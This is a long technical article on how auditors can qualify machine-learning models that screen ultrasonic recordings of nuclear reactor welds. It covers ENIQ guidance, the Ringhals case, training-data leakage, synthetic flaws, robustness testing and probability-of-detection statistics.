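The security rules resemble those of a school exam. During a blind trial, staff conceal the identification marks on the mock-ups and watch the candidates continuously. Afterwards, they lock away the mock-ups and their drawings. Nobody should reuse a practice piece in a blind trial or take recordings off the site. ENIQ asks for particular care with equipment that has an electronic memory, which would include any computer running a model.

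### Changes for machine learning

ENIQ's guidance on qualifying models, Recommended Practice 13, dates from 2021. It still appears to be current, because ENIQ's April 2026 methodology cites that issue. The guidance mostly keeps the ordinary process but changes some important steps.

The developer must freeze the model before qualification. If the model kept learning, the version in the plant would soon differ from the one in the trial. ENIQ mentions that a developer could train a second model on new inspection data while the frozen one remains in use. Inspectors couldn't use the second model's results until it had qualified as a new version.

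Someone must also create a qualification dataset, a set of recordings for the final test that is separate from those the developer used to train the model and check its progress. In an ordinary qualification, the confidential material is mostly metal test pieces and their drawings. When a model is involved, the qualification body must also protect the recordings, which are much easier to copy.

The largest change is to the trials. ENIQ recommends replacing the open trial of the procedure and the blind trial of the operator with a single blind trial that tests both, because a model reduces the operator's role. Another good reason is that an open trial is informative when the vendor can explain why each signal indicates a flaw, and a model provides no such explanation. A developer who knew the flaws could also train the model until it recognised all of them.

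Combining the trials makes it harder to tell where a weakness lies. When a flaw is missed in a combined trial, the cause could be a poor recording, the model, or an analyst who dismissed the model's mark. ENIQ's general methodology still recommends testing procedures and people separately for this reason. The qualification body can avoid most of this ambiguity by saving the model's output before any analyst sees it. The flow chart in Recommended Practice 13 also keeps a separate blind qualification for human analysts, after the qualification of the procedure and software.

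"Blind" also means something different for a model. A human analyst must not know where the flaws are during the trial. A frozen model's output cannot change, so it does not matter if the developer learns where the flaws are once the trial has begun. Recordings of the blind mock-ups must instead be kept out of the model's development. If they were in the training data, or if the developer used them to choose between versions or set the threshold, the trial would partly measure how well the model had been fitted to those mock-ups. ENIQ therefore wants the trial to be independent of the model's development and of the evidence in the technical justification.

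The choice of flaws changes too. Ordinary trials include "worst-case" flaws, usually ones that are physically hard to detect, such as a crack tilted so that it reflects little sound back to the probe. These remain useful for testing models, but a model can also miss a crack that a person would find obvious, because its training data contained too few similar cracks. ENIQ suggests that flaw types under-represented in the training data may count as worst cases for the model.

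To choose such flaws, the qualification body needs an accurate description of the training data, and it gets this from the vendor's technical justification. A vendor who exaggerated the variety of the data would steer the trial away from the model's weak points. The qualification body may therefore want to ask for the data itself, or at least a sample.

The trial may also include flaws smaller than the detection target. The model doesn't have to find them, but they show how much margin it has. If the target is 4 mm, a model that also finds most 3 mm cracks is more reassuring than one that finds every crack at 4 mm and none at 3.5 mm.

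ENIQ would sometimes allow a model to qualify without a new trial, for example when plants have already used it in similar settings and the vendor can show that its input data has not changed. This could save a lot of money, although small changes in data are hard to rule out.

### Matching the scrutiny to the consequences

Full-scale mock-ups are expensive, so requiring them for every pipe would make little sense. In Sweden, the inspection groups decide which components need a qualified inspection. ENIQ's Recommended Practice 8, *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025), describes a way to decide how much evidence each qualification needs.

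The licensee gives the inspection a numbered qualification level, sometimes with the regulator's agreement. ENIQ finds three levels practical. The level depends mainly on the component's importance for safety and on how much the plant relies on the inspection to keep the component sound. An inspection that is the only safeguard for a weld deserves a higher level than one the plant supplements with continuous monitoring. Uncertainty about crack growth, or past failures at similar plants, can also influence the level. ENIQ deliberately gives no formula and leaves the choice to informed judgement.

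Some plants rank their components by risk, calculated as the probability of failure multiplied by its consequence. A reactor vessel can rank low because it is so unlikely to fail. ENIQ accepts that a very severe consequence can justify a high level by itself. This seems wise, because the estimate that failure is unlikely may be based partly on the assumption that inspections work.

The qualification body then decides what evidence the level requires. At the highest level, it is likely to want a detailed technical justification and trials on complex replicas of the component with flaws as realistic as possible. At a lower level, flat plates with machined notches may be enough. In the simplest case, the vendor only has to write a short statement of capability based on existing evidence. Higher levels generally require a more independent qualification body.

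A new technique calls for more extensive tests than an established one at the same level, but it doesn't change the level, because it doesn't make the component any more dangerous. A model for reading scans of reactor-head tubes should face heavy demands both because the component is dangerous and because the technique is new.

The licensee sets the level and also pays for the evidence that level requires, which is a weakness of this arrangement. The regulator's agreement is the obvious check, but ENIQ mentions it only for some cases.

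### The Ringhals qualification

At Ringhals, the model screens the recordings first, and ENIQ treats this as replacing part of the human analysis. Analysts rely on the model for the areas it leaves unmarked, so its qualification must concentrate on whether it finds flaws and locates them correctly.

According to EPRI Journal, the qualification had an open part and a blind part, so it seems to have been closer to the ordinary Swedish process than to ENIQ's single blind trial. In the blind part, the model had to find every known flaw before the analysts could review any data. The analysts then received the marked areas along with the complete recordings and took their own part of the test. Leif Esp, an EPRI programme manager, said that everyone who took the test passed with the model's help.

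The order of the test was sensible because an analyst who concentrates on marked areas will probably overlook whatever the model misses, which limits how well any analyst can do. Requiring the model to find everything held it to SQC's standard for procedures, which is stricter than its standard for people.

Vattenfall then used the system in two consecutive outages. In the first, the analysts didn't trust the model and checked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the second outage they relied on it from the start. The checking was a reasonable precaution, but it is weak evidence of the model's reliability. Cracks in reactor heads are rare, so several days of data could easily contain none that a mediocre model would miss.

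#### Who knew where the flaws were?

EPRI was both a developer of the model and the supplier of the American mock-ups used in the trials, so some of its staff presumably knew where the flaws were. A blind trial should keep these two roles apart. SQC examined the mock-ups before approving them, which could establish that they resembled the tubes at Ringhals and contained suitable flaws, but not that the model's developers had never used recordings of the mock-ups.

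The public accounts do not explain how SQC and EPRI dealt with this. EPRI has long experience of keeping test flaws secret in its American programme. EPRI Journal (2026) describes how staff monitored borrowed laboratory rooms one by one until the programme moved to a secure building in 2011. Those precautions keep candidates from seeing the answers. For Ringhals, it also matters whether EPRI kept its own model developers from seeing them.

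A general plan from EPRI gives some idea of how the trial may have worked. *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (Czeszumska, 2025), a set of slides for an International Atomic Energy Agency conference in September 2025, outlines how a first qualification might work. The developers would give the frozen model to the qualification body, and the model would then process recordings made in advance. If it left any flawed region unmarked, it would fail. Otherwise, a human candidate would review the marked areas and pass or fail on the usual criteria.

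The slides also show EPRI's model running in a box that processes ultrasonic files on site, so the data stays local. A qualification body could keep such a box in a locked room and run the whole trial without sending the developers any recordings. The body would need to wipe or keep the box afterwards.

These measures would protect the trial once the model was frozen. Less is known about what happened before then. EPRI Journal reports that the developers trained the model on recordings from cancelled or decommissioned components and added virtual flaws for more variety. If that description is complete, the training data contained no recordings of the mock-ups. But Czeszumska also reports that the model had accurately marked flawed regions in data from the American qualification programme, in a test that used more than five times as much data as an ordinary procedure would need to qualify.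 It is not public whether any of this data came from the mock-ups that EPRI sent to Sweden. If it did, the developers would have known in advance that their model could find those flaws, and the trial would have been blind only for the analysts.

#### What the public can check

Nearly everything public about the case comes from the developers. EPRI publishes EPRI Journal. ASNT's news item closely follows PR Newswire's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), a press release from Espoo, Finland, where Trueflaw is based, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. The release, published on 3 June, dates the inspection to "this week", while ASNT gives 3 June.

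The developers report that the model found every flaw in the blind trial, but their accounts omit the number and size of the flaws and the number of false calls. Finding five out of five large cracks would be far less impressive than finding fifty out of fifty small ones.

SQC's qualification dossier should contain these details, along with the recorded data and any departures from SQC's own rules. The dossier is confidential under the Swedish scheme. Some secrecy is necessary because a mock-up becomes useless for blind trials once candidates know its flaws. But the totals could probably be published without revealing where the flaws are, and ENIQ already allows a qualification body to pass on statistics about success in a trial. The Swedish scheme also lets others receive the results by specific agreement, so another plant considering the model could ask to see them.

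## Will the model work on the parts it will meet?

A frozen model can pass its trial and still fail at the plant if the recordings there differ from its training recordings. Two rounds of experiments for the NRC, on the same collection of test welds, show that a small change can stop a network from finding flaws.

### Moving a network to a different weld

In *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (2023), Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition model, to sort B-scans into "flaw" and "no flaw". A B-scan is a cross-section of the metal, built from the echoes a probe receives as it moves along a line.

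The training images came from one steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 10 cm long and 30 percent of the plate's thickness deep. The researchers tested the network on other pieces, and on the same plate with a different probe or beam angle.

| Test recordings (Sun and colleagues) | Flaw images found | False calls on sound images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another plate with similar saw cuts | 83% | 5% | 88% |
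| Pipe with three cracks and four saw cuts | 89% | 14% | 88% |
| Pipe section with three cracks beyond the weld | 31% | 8% | 76% |
| Weld between different metals, with four cracks | 7% | 2% | 85% |
| The training plate, with a different type of probe | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| The training plate, with the beam at 60° instead of 45° | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The last two rows are the most striking because the network had been trained on those same saw cuts. A different probe or angle changed the echoes so much that the network no longer recognised most of the cuts.

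The cracks in the pipes were thermal fatigue cracks, which manufacturers grow by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal. They are rougher than saw cuts, but that does not seem to explain the poor result on the pipe section, because the network recognised at least 83 percent of the images of each thermal fatigue crack in the other pipe. In the pipe section, the cracks lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross weld metal, which weakens and scatters it. Sun and colleagues also suggest that these cracks were relatively small, which seems doubtful because the network did worst on the largest one. That crack reached two-thirds of the way through the wall, and the network recognised 16 percent of its images.

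In 2025, Elen and colleagues used the same plate and pipe section again, but trained on recordings from a phased-array probe, which steers its beam electronically. This was the network that missed all 128 flawed images and still scored 73 percent for accuracy. The team's two networks that found nearly every flawed image in the other pipe were trained on the same plate, so training on saw cuts can't fully explain the misses.

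On that second pipe, the team also tried a method that needed no labels. It reduced each image to a few numbers and grouped similar images, and the groups matched the flawed and sound images perfectly. But the method used only images from that pipe, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on another.

In 2023 the Oak Ridge network also scored 73 percent on the pipe section twice, once after a change of probe and once after the researchers skipped a step in preparing the images. Both times it flagged no flaws, so its score was just the share of images without flaws. An auditor who sees an accuracy close to that share should ask how many flaws the model found.

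These results affect how an auditor should write the scope of validity, which lists the components, materials, flaw types, equipment and settings the approval covers. A scope of "cracks in stainless-steel welds" would be far too broad for the Oak Ridge network. It would have to name the probe type, the beam angle and the side of the weld from which the probe works.

A different method may transfer better. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) worked with two of the Oak Ridge researchers on four weld specimens. They trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one specimen and tested them on the other three. They extracted a compact set of features describing how the echoes change as the probe moves, rather than relying on raw images alone. They report good performance on the unfamiliar specimens, so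 a model trained on a small set won't necessarily fail elsewhere.

The researchers wanted a model that works on different specimens under one inspection procedure, which is easier than building one that also works with a new probe. If researchers in such a study adjust their method after seeing its results on the other three specimens, they need a fifth specimen to test it fairly.

### Checking the training data

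An auditor can predict some of these failures before any trial by examining the training data. For each recording, the developer should be able to state which component or mock-up it came from, who recorded it, which probe and settings they used, and who labelled it.

The auditor also needs to know what is actually in the metal, the ground truth, and how it was established. Cutting a piece open gives the strongest evidence. For a mock-up, the manufacturer's specification is good evidence if someone has checked the finished flaws against it. An analyst's reading of the echoes is much weaker evidence, because analysts make mistakes that a model trained on their labels can learn. At Palisades, analysts misclassified the signals from cracks for eleven years. Training a model on those recordings with the original labels would have taught it that such cracks were sound metal.

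"Sound" labels need particular care because, in plant data, they often mean only that nobody reported a flaw. According to EPRI Journal, EPRI's training data came from cancelled and decommissioned components. Cancelled components never entered service, so they can't contain cracks caused by service and are a good source of sound examples. A component from an old plant, though, might contain a crack that every inspector missed.

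A label can be in the wrong place even when everyone agrees that a crack exists. Sun and colleagues found that small shifts in a scan's starting point led to wrong labels at the ends of flaws. Preliminary analysis suggested that such errors could reduce accuracy by 20 percent or more. The researchers gave the images at the ends a separate "transition" label and left them out of training. If a developer does this, an auditor should check that the test still includes such images, since the plant's recordings will include the ends of cracks.

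The labels must also be as detailed as the output the developer promises. Software can either mark a whole region for review or pick out each suspicious echo. EPRI notes in a technical brief that picking out individual echoes requires more training data and more detailed labels.

#### Does the data cover the scope?

The auditor can compare the training data with the proposed scope in a grid. The rows might list flaw types, sizes and positions, and the columns might list materials and probe settings. Each cell contains the number of different flaws in the data for that combination.

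An auditor assessing the variety of cracks in a dataset should count flaws rather than images. For each probe setting, Sun and colleagues had 1,556 images of only 26 flaws, or about 60 images per flaw. A developer could truthfully describe this as well over a thousand examples, but for the auditor's purpose the sample size is 26.

Some cells will be empty. The developer can then collect more data, or the auditor can narrow the scope or include the missing kinds of flaw in the blind trial. Physical reasoning may fill a few gaps. If a model reliably finds cracks 3 mm and 5 mm deep in otherwise identical conditions, the lack of data at 4 mm is not much of a concern. The Oak Ridge results suggest that auditors should be far less willing to accept gaps in probe type or weld material.

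Sound metal needs its own grid, covering ordinary welds, repaired welds, changes in wall thickness and anything else that produces an echo. If the training data contains no repaired welds, the model might mark every repair as a flaw. Worse, if the only repaired welds in the data are sound, the model might learn to ignore cracks near repairs.

More training data helps only if it adds variety. Sun and colleagues doubled their training data by adding the second plate, whose saw cuts resembled those in the first. Accuracy hardly changed on the pipe with mixed flaws. On the pipe section with cracks beyond the weld, the network now detected 95 percent of the flaw images, but it also misclassified half of the images without flaws, and accuracy fell from 76 to 62 percent. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Assessment of Machine Learning for Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation of Alkali–Silica Reaction*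 (2024), a study of damaged concrete, similarly recommends training data with a broader range than the test data.

ENIQ says nobody can determine in advance how many training samples a model needs. It suggests developers show how performance improves as they add labelled data. If performance levels off, more data of the same kind probably won't help. But performance can still be poor when it levels off, and these results don't show how the model will perform in conditions missing from the test data.

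### How one flaw can inflate a score

Held-back recordings give a fair test only if they are independent of the training data. Images from the same scan are not independent of each other, because the probe moves only about a millimetre between them and neighbouring images of a crack are nearly identical. If one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the developer is testing the model on nearly the same image it was trained on, which is called leakage.

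Suppose a developer has 50 images of each of ten cracks, and the model has largely memorised the cracks it trained on. It recognises every image of those cracks, but only 40 percent of the images of a new crack.

The developer shuffles the 500 images and sets aside 100 for testing. All ten cracks will almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, so the model recognises all 100 test images. If the developer instead sets aside every image of two cracks, the model recognises only 40 of the 100 test images. Every crack at the plant will be new to the model, so 40 percent is the better estimate of how well it will do there.

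Leakage can also occur when the training and test flaws are different but are in the same piece of metal. Sun and colleagues trained a network on the three thermal fatigue cracks in one pipe. It detected flaws in 92 percent of the images of the four saw cuts in that pipe, but in only 2 percent, 20 percent and none of the flaw images from the other three stainless-steel specimens. The network had probably learned how flaws looked in that particular pipe, so the 92 percent is poor evidence of transfer from cracks to saw cuts. The researchers concluded that it may be best never to divide one specimen between training and testing.

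ENIQ requires that no training sample appear in the test data and that the two sets be independent. Shuffling neighbouring images and splitting them between the sets would meet the first requirement, since no two images are exactly the same, but the sets would hardly be independent. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the flaw and specimen behind every image, and check that no specimen appears in both sets. If the developer can't produce the list, it is safest to disregard the test score and test the model on fresh specimens.

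### Virtual flaws and simulated data

Developers are tempted to divide specimens because they have so few. Real cracks are scarce because engineers repair or replace cracked parts, and often change a design after a few similar failures. Owners rarely cut up a reactor part just to find out how deep its crack was. Making cracked specimens also takes time and money. Watson (2026) says in *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration*, a set of EPRI slides, that validating new inspection technology can take several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of ultrasonic data.

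The simplest remedy is data augmentation, making altered copies of existing recordings. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, in *Anomaly Detection of Weld Flaws Using Ultrasonic B-scan Images and Autoencoder*, made small changes to the position, size and amplitude of their images. Elen and colleagues also added noise and applied filters.

Elen and colleagues compared an anomaly-detection network before and after augmentation, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98 in one set of results and from 0.97 to 0.999 in the other. The higher range is presumably the one after augmentation, because they present the comparison as evidence that rich training data matters. An auditor who wants to rely on the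 improvement should confirm this with the laboratories.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a model will find any flaws. Suppose every flaw scores 0.9, every sound spot scores 0.5, and the threshold is 0.6. If a new probe lowers all the scores by 0.4, the flaws still score higher than the sound spots, and the AUC is still 1. But the flaws now score 0.5, so the frozen model misses them all.

A virtual flaw is a more ambitious kind of augmentation. The developer records a crack in one place, separates its echoes from the background, and inserts them into a recording of flaw-free metal elsewhere. The software can also alter the echoes to imitate a larger or smaller crack. The developer thus gets examples of cracks in many positions without having to manufacture them. EPRI's head-inspection model was trained partly on virtual flaws, and the technology was the subject of a presentation at the NRC's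 January 2026 meeting with industry.

A thousand virtual flaws made from five cracks still represent only five cracks. When Sun and colleagues reviewed about 135 papers on machine learning and ultrasonic weld inspection, they could not tell whether augmentation added information or only increased the number of signals. The auditor's grid should therefore record original cracks separately from virtual ones. All copies of a crack have to stay in the same set as the original, or data will leak between the training and test sets.

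Inserting a flaw could also leave traces, such as a slight change in the noise around it. A model might learn to detect these traces instead of the cracks, and would then do well on virtual flaws but badly at the plant. The auditor can check for this by asking the developer to use the same software to insert echoes from undamaged metal. If the model marks these patches as flaws, it has learned to detect the editing.

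Simulation uses physics instead of recordings to calculate how sound would travel through a part and reflect from a crack of a given shape. It can produce data for cracks that nobody has recorded, but Watson cautions that simulated data may be slow to compute and sometimes isn't fully realistic. Watson proposes training a network to generate ultrasonic data with less computation, beginning with flaws such as corrosion and machined notches.

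#### How to tell whether synthetic flaws are realistic

Watson lists signal-to-noise ratio, the accuracy of the echoes' timing and strength, and mean square error (the average squared difference between the synthetic and real signals) as possible measures of realism. These measures can reveal a poor imitation, but a good score doesn't prove that the imitation is adequate. The echo from a crack tip may be faint and occupy a tiny part of the image, so a synthetic image that omits it could have a very small mean square error and still lack something the model needs to learn.

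Experienced analysts can also try to pick out the synthetic images from a mixture of real and synthetic images. If they succeed, the synthetic images need more work, but even if they fail, a network might still detect differences that people overlook.

The most convincing evidence comes from tests on real flaws. The developer trains the model with synthetic data and tests it on physical cracks that played no part in creating that data. Ideally, the developer also trains a second copy without the synthetic data and compares the two on the same cracks. If the synthetic data improves results across several specimens, it is useful regardless of how realistic the images look.

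ENIQ accepts physical reasoning and studies of individual parameters as support for synthetic data, which is useful when there are too few physical cracks to cover the whole scope. But the final trial should not depend on virtual flaws from the software that supplied the training data. Any unrealistic feature of those flaws would then be in both the training and trial data, and the model could pass because of it.

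### Testing the tolerances

Scans vary even on the right part with the right probe. An operator may set the gain (how much the equipment amplifies the echoes) slightly higher, the probe may wear, or a rough surface may let less sound through. The inspection procedure allows some variation, and the auditor has to find out whether the model works across the full range it allows.

Gain alone can greatly affect how many flaws a model finds. Sun and colleagues normally rescaled their images to a common gain, which for one image meant amplifying the signal about fourfold. When they skipped this step for the test images, the share of flaw images found fell from 83 to 28 percent on the second plate but rose from 89 to 94 percent on the pipe with mixed flaws. A developer who had tested only the pipe might have concluded that gain didn't matter.

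When the researchers left out the cropping that removed surface noise and repeated reflections, the network found nothing on the second plate and 40 percent on the pipe. The software that prepares the images is therefore as much a part of the qualified model as the network's weights, and the developer should freeze both.

To test robustness, an auditor can start with recordings of known flaws and change one condition at a time, up to the limits in the procedure. If the procedure allows the gain to vary by 2 decibels either way, the auditor tests both extremes. Software can alter the gain or add noise to an existing recording. A worn or tilted probe or a rough surface requires new scans, because they change the echoes in ways that are hard to imitate.

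A model may tolerate low gain and a rough surface separately but miss a crack when they occur together. Four such conditions, each at its upper or lower limit, give only 16 combinations, so testing all of them is often feasible.

The auditor should look at the scores as well as the number of missed flaws. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a crack's score falls from 0.9 to 0.62 at the lowest permitted gain. The model still finds the crack, but the score is only 0.02 above the threshold. The developer could tighten the gain tolerance, lower the threshold or retrain the model on more varied recordings. Lowering the threshold or retraining would produce a different system, which would need testing again.

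### Recordings outside the scope

Eventually, someone will give the model a recording it was not approved for. The best protection is software that checks the recorded probe type, angle, gain and component against the approved list before the model runs, and rejects anything that doesn't match. This catches mistakes such as opening the wrong file, but not a wrongly recorded setting or an unexpected change in the metal.

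ENIQ suggests watching the false-call rate for signs of trouble. Nearly all the metal in an inspection is sound, so there are many more opportunities for false calls than for missed flaws. If the data becomes unfamiliar, ENIQ expects false calls to increase first.

When Sun and colleagues trained a network with the beam at 60° and tested it at 45°, it classified 84 percent of the flaw-free images as flawed, an error that is easy to notice. But when they changed the type of probe, the network trained on the plate made no false calls on any of the four specimens, and it also found no flaws on three of them. A monitor that checked only for an increase in false calls would have missed this failure. It makes sense to set a lower limit as well, so that an unusually clean result also prompts a check.

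Another option is a second model that checks whether a recording resembles those it was trained on. The autoencoder that Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer tested for finding flaws could be adapted for this. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. If it is trained only on images of metal without flaws, it reconstructs similar images well and others badly. A large error could therefore come from a crack or from an unsuitable recording, such as one made with the wrong probe. A crack affects only a few neighbouring images, whereas the wrong probe should affect nearly all of them, which could help the software tell the two apart.

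The auditor should test these checks with unsuitable recordings, such as ones made at the wrong angle, on another alloy or with a poorly connected probe. The auditor can then count how many of these the system rejects, and how many good recordings it rejects by mistake. After a rejection, an analyst needs to review the whole recording, because a warning would offer little protection if staff could dismiss it and still rely on the model for the areas it left unmarked.

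### Is the plant running the tested version?

All this testing applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* compares the two versions of the commercial model tested at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They arrived only about three months apart, but a plant that installed the later version based on the earlier one's results would have had a different balance of errors from the one its auditor accepted.

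A version number on the screen is weak evidence, because somebody can change a file and forget to change the number. A checksum, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, is better because with a suitable method even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The auditor records checksums for the network's weights, the software that prepares the images and the file containing the threshold. Before an inspection, the plant recalculates them and compares them with the auditor's record.

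Matching checksums show that the files are the same, but a different computer or software library may still process them slightly differently. The plant should also run the model on a few reference recordings and compare the scores with those from the audit. The recordings should include flaws that score just above the threshold, since a small difference could turn one into a miss. They should not come from the secret trial data, which would no longer be secret once the plant had a copy.

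### What heat maps can add

An auditor may also want to know why the model marked a particular spot. The usual tool is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score. One way to make it is to have software cover each small patch of the image in turn, run the model again and record how far the score falls. The software then colours the patches that caused the largest falls.

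Heat maps can show when a model is right for the wrong reason. If the map highlights the edge of the specimen instead of the crack's echo, the model may have learned to recognise the specimen. Heat maps are therefore useful for checking for leakage and traces of virtual flaws. An auditor can then remove the crack's echo from the image. If the score stays high, it did not depend on the echo.

But a map shows only where the model responded. It might highlight the correct echo without showing whether the model used the echo's shape, its strength or its distance from the weld, and that choice could greatly change the results on another part. A sensible map for one crack also doesn't show that the model will find the next. Missed flaws are the main danger, and an auditor who doesn't know a crack is there has no reason to examine the map at that spot.

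Some heat maps mostly trace the prominent features of an image, whatever the model has learned. The auditor can test for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and making the map again. If the map hardly changes, the auditor can learn little about the model from it.

Lloyd's Register includes explainability among the issues that AI raises for inspection, but Elen and colleagues still listed it as future work in their June 2025 evaluation. For now, heat maps are better for finding reasons to reject a model than for deciding to accept one. Without tests on new specimens, they don't establish whether the model will work on the parts it will inspect.

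## How reliable is the model, and how many test flaws prove it?

A trial on fresh specimens gives the auditor a count, such as ten flaws found out of ten. A model that misses one flaw in ten on average would still find all ten about a third of the time. An auditor can use fairly simple statistics to work out how much a count proves, which is usually less than people expect.

### The POD curve

The probability of detection (POD) depends on flaw size, so engineers usually plot it as a curve. The horizontal axis shows flaw depth, often as a share of the wall thickness, and the vertical axis shows POD from 0 to 100 percent. An ideal inspection would produce a step, with a POD of zero up to some depth and 100 percent beyond it. Real curves look more like a stretched S, because over some range of depths an inspection finds some flaws and misses others.

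A frozen model's results vary only because the flaws and scans vary. Cracks of the same depth differ in shape, tilt and surroundings, and a POD of 90 percent at 4 mm means that the model finds nine out of ten cracks of that depth. Running the model again on the same recording won't reveal a crack it missed, whereas a second analyst might notice something the first overlooked.

Meyer and Holmes (2022), in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, give the usual formula for trials that record only a hit or a miss:

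POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ + β₂a))

Here a is the depth of the flaw and e is about 2.718. Software calculates the values of β₁ and β₂ that make the observed hits and misses most likely. If these are −4 and 2, with depth in millimetres, the POD is 12 percent at 1 mm, 50 percent at 2 mm, 88 percent at 3 mm and 98 percent at 4 mm.

This curve reaches 90 percent at a depth of 3.1 mm, which engineers call a90. This a90 value is an estimate, since a different set of test flaws would have produced a slightly different curve. The software therefore also plots a lower 95 percent confidence limit as a second curve. The depth at which this lower curve reaches 90 percent is called a90/95. If a90/95 is 3.8 mm, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model finds at least 90 percent of flaws 3.8 mm deep. With more test flaws the two curves move closer together, so a developer can usually reduce a90/95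 by paying for a larger trial, without changing the model.

Other industries often design around a90/95. It has carried less weight in nuclear studies, and Meyer and Holmes, citing ENIQ, call it arbitrary. a90/95 also allows an inspection to miss one in ten flaws of the stated size, which is a high miss rate for a reactor head.

#### How many flaws, and of what size?

According to a US military handbook that Meyer and Holmes review, a test that produces hit-or-miss data should include at least 60 flaws, and 120 would give a significantly more precise result. If the equipment records the strength of each signal, 40 flaws are enough, because the strength shows how narrowly the inspection found or missed each one. An auditor should be wary if a developer proposes using only 40 flaws by treating the model's score as a signal strength. The method relies on the signal growing in a regular way with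 the size of the flaw, but a network's score may jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The handbook recommends concentrating the flaws in the size range where the curve rises steeply, and warns that trials tend to include too many large flaws because small ones are hard to make. If a model finds every flaw, or every flaw above a certain depth and none below, there is no curve to fit. Meyer and Holmes describe an exercise in which some teams' results had such a sharp break, probably because the teams applied rigid thresholds. A frozen model also applies a rigid threshold, so its results might well show the same break.

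Analysts sometimes get round this by adding invented data points. In that exercise, a team at Aalto University added 20 misses at a depth of zero, because nobody can detect a flaw that doesn't exist. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added points with a POD of 50 percent at both ends of the range. Meyer and Holmes acknowledge that such points could be used to manipulate the result, and they want analysts to justify them and report their effect. The auditor should ask for the raw hits and misses as well as the curve.

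The raw results can also show a weakness that is not visible in the formula. In an international trial called PARENT, inspection teams examined pipe welds between different metals. They found 44 percent of the circumferential cracks that were less than 10 percent of the wall thickness deep, 91 percent of those 20 to 30 percent deep, and only about 88 percent of those 30 to 70 percent deep. The formula does not reproduce this plateau, because with a positive β₂ it keeps rising towards 100 percent. An auditor who looked only at a fitted curve could conclude that deep cracks would not be missed. This would be a particularly bad assumption with learned models, since the Oak Ridge network did worst on the largest crack in its pipe section.

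Even a large set of results from ordinary qualification trials is a poor substitute for a dedicated POD study. EPRI's American programme recorded 1,675 attempts to find circumferential flaws in one class of weld, but many more were hits than misses. Meyer and Holmes report that the resulting POD curve was much flatter than those from PARENT and an earlier international trial, with a higher POD for shallow flaws and a lower one for deep flaws.

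### What ten out of ten proves

Few qualification trials have enough flaws to fit a probability of detection (POD) curve. The auditor can instead treat all flaws at or above the detection target as one group with a single POD, p.

If the flaws are independent of each other, the chance of finding all n of them is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. A model with a low POD could still find them all, but it would need luck. The auditor looks for the POD at which that luck would occur only 5 percent of the time:

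pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the model detects all n test flaws, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that its true probability of detection (POD) is at least 0.05^(1/n). With any lower POD, the chance of detecting every flaw would be less than 5 percent.

| Flaws in the trial, all found | Lower 95% limit on POD | Chance that a model with 90% POD finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
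| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 29 | 90% | 5% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 99% | Practically none |

As a rule of thumb, if a model finds all n flaws in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The rule slightly overstates this limit for small trials. No number of test flaws can prove that a model finds every flaw, although the definition of a detection target refers to certainty.

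A trial that allows one miss needs 46 flaws to prove what 29 would prove with no misses. The chance of at most one miss in n flaws is pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹, where p is the POD. With a POD of 90 percent, this chance is 5.2 percent for 45 flaws and 4.8 percent for 46, so 46 is the smallest number that brings it below 5 percent.

A confident developer might still prefer the larger trial. A model with a true POD of 99 percent has only a 75 percent chance of finding 29 out of 29 cracks, but a 92 percent chance of finding at least 45 out of 46. Both trials set the same standard of proof, but the larger one is less likely to reject a good model because of one chance miss.

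The parties must choose between the 29-flaw and 46-flaw plans beforehand. Suppose they plan for 29 flaws, the model misses one, and they then add 17 more and apply the rule for 46. A model with a POD of 90 percent now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from just under 5 percent to about 7 percent. Repeating the whole test raises the chance even more. With ten fresh flaws each time, the same model has a 35 percent chance of passing on the first attempt and a 72 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. SQC's rules set no limit on attempts for a procedure, so the auditor should keep a record of every attempt, including those that failed.

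### Sixty images of one crack

These calculations treat each flaw as an independent trial. Neighbouring images of one crack are too alike to count separately.

If a model recognised all 1,556 of the Oak Ridge images and its developer entered that number into the formula, the lower limit on POD would be 99.8 percent, or a miss rate of at most one in 500. If the developer instead entered 26, the number of flaws in those images, the lower limit would be 89 percent, or a miss rate of up to one in nine.

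If the images of a crack vary, the effective number of independent tests could lie between the number of flaws and the number of images. It depends on the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results for neighbouring images are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m images of each flaw, a total of n images is equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 26 flaws with 60 images each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,560 images are equivalent to about 51. But the developer would first have to estimate the correlation, and it is simpler and safer to count each flaw once.

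The auditor then has to define a hit. The Oak Ridge network marked only 16 percent of the images of that largest crack. If one marked image is enough to bring an analyst to the spot, the crack counts as found. But under the same rule, a few wrongly marked images scattered along a weld would count as several false calls. SQC's rule is based on position. According to Hjern, a report counts as a detection if it places at least half of the flaw's length, and its sideways position, within 10 mm of the true location.

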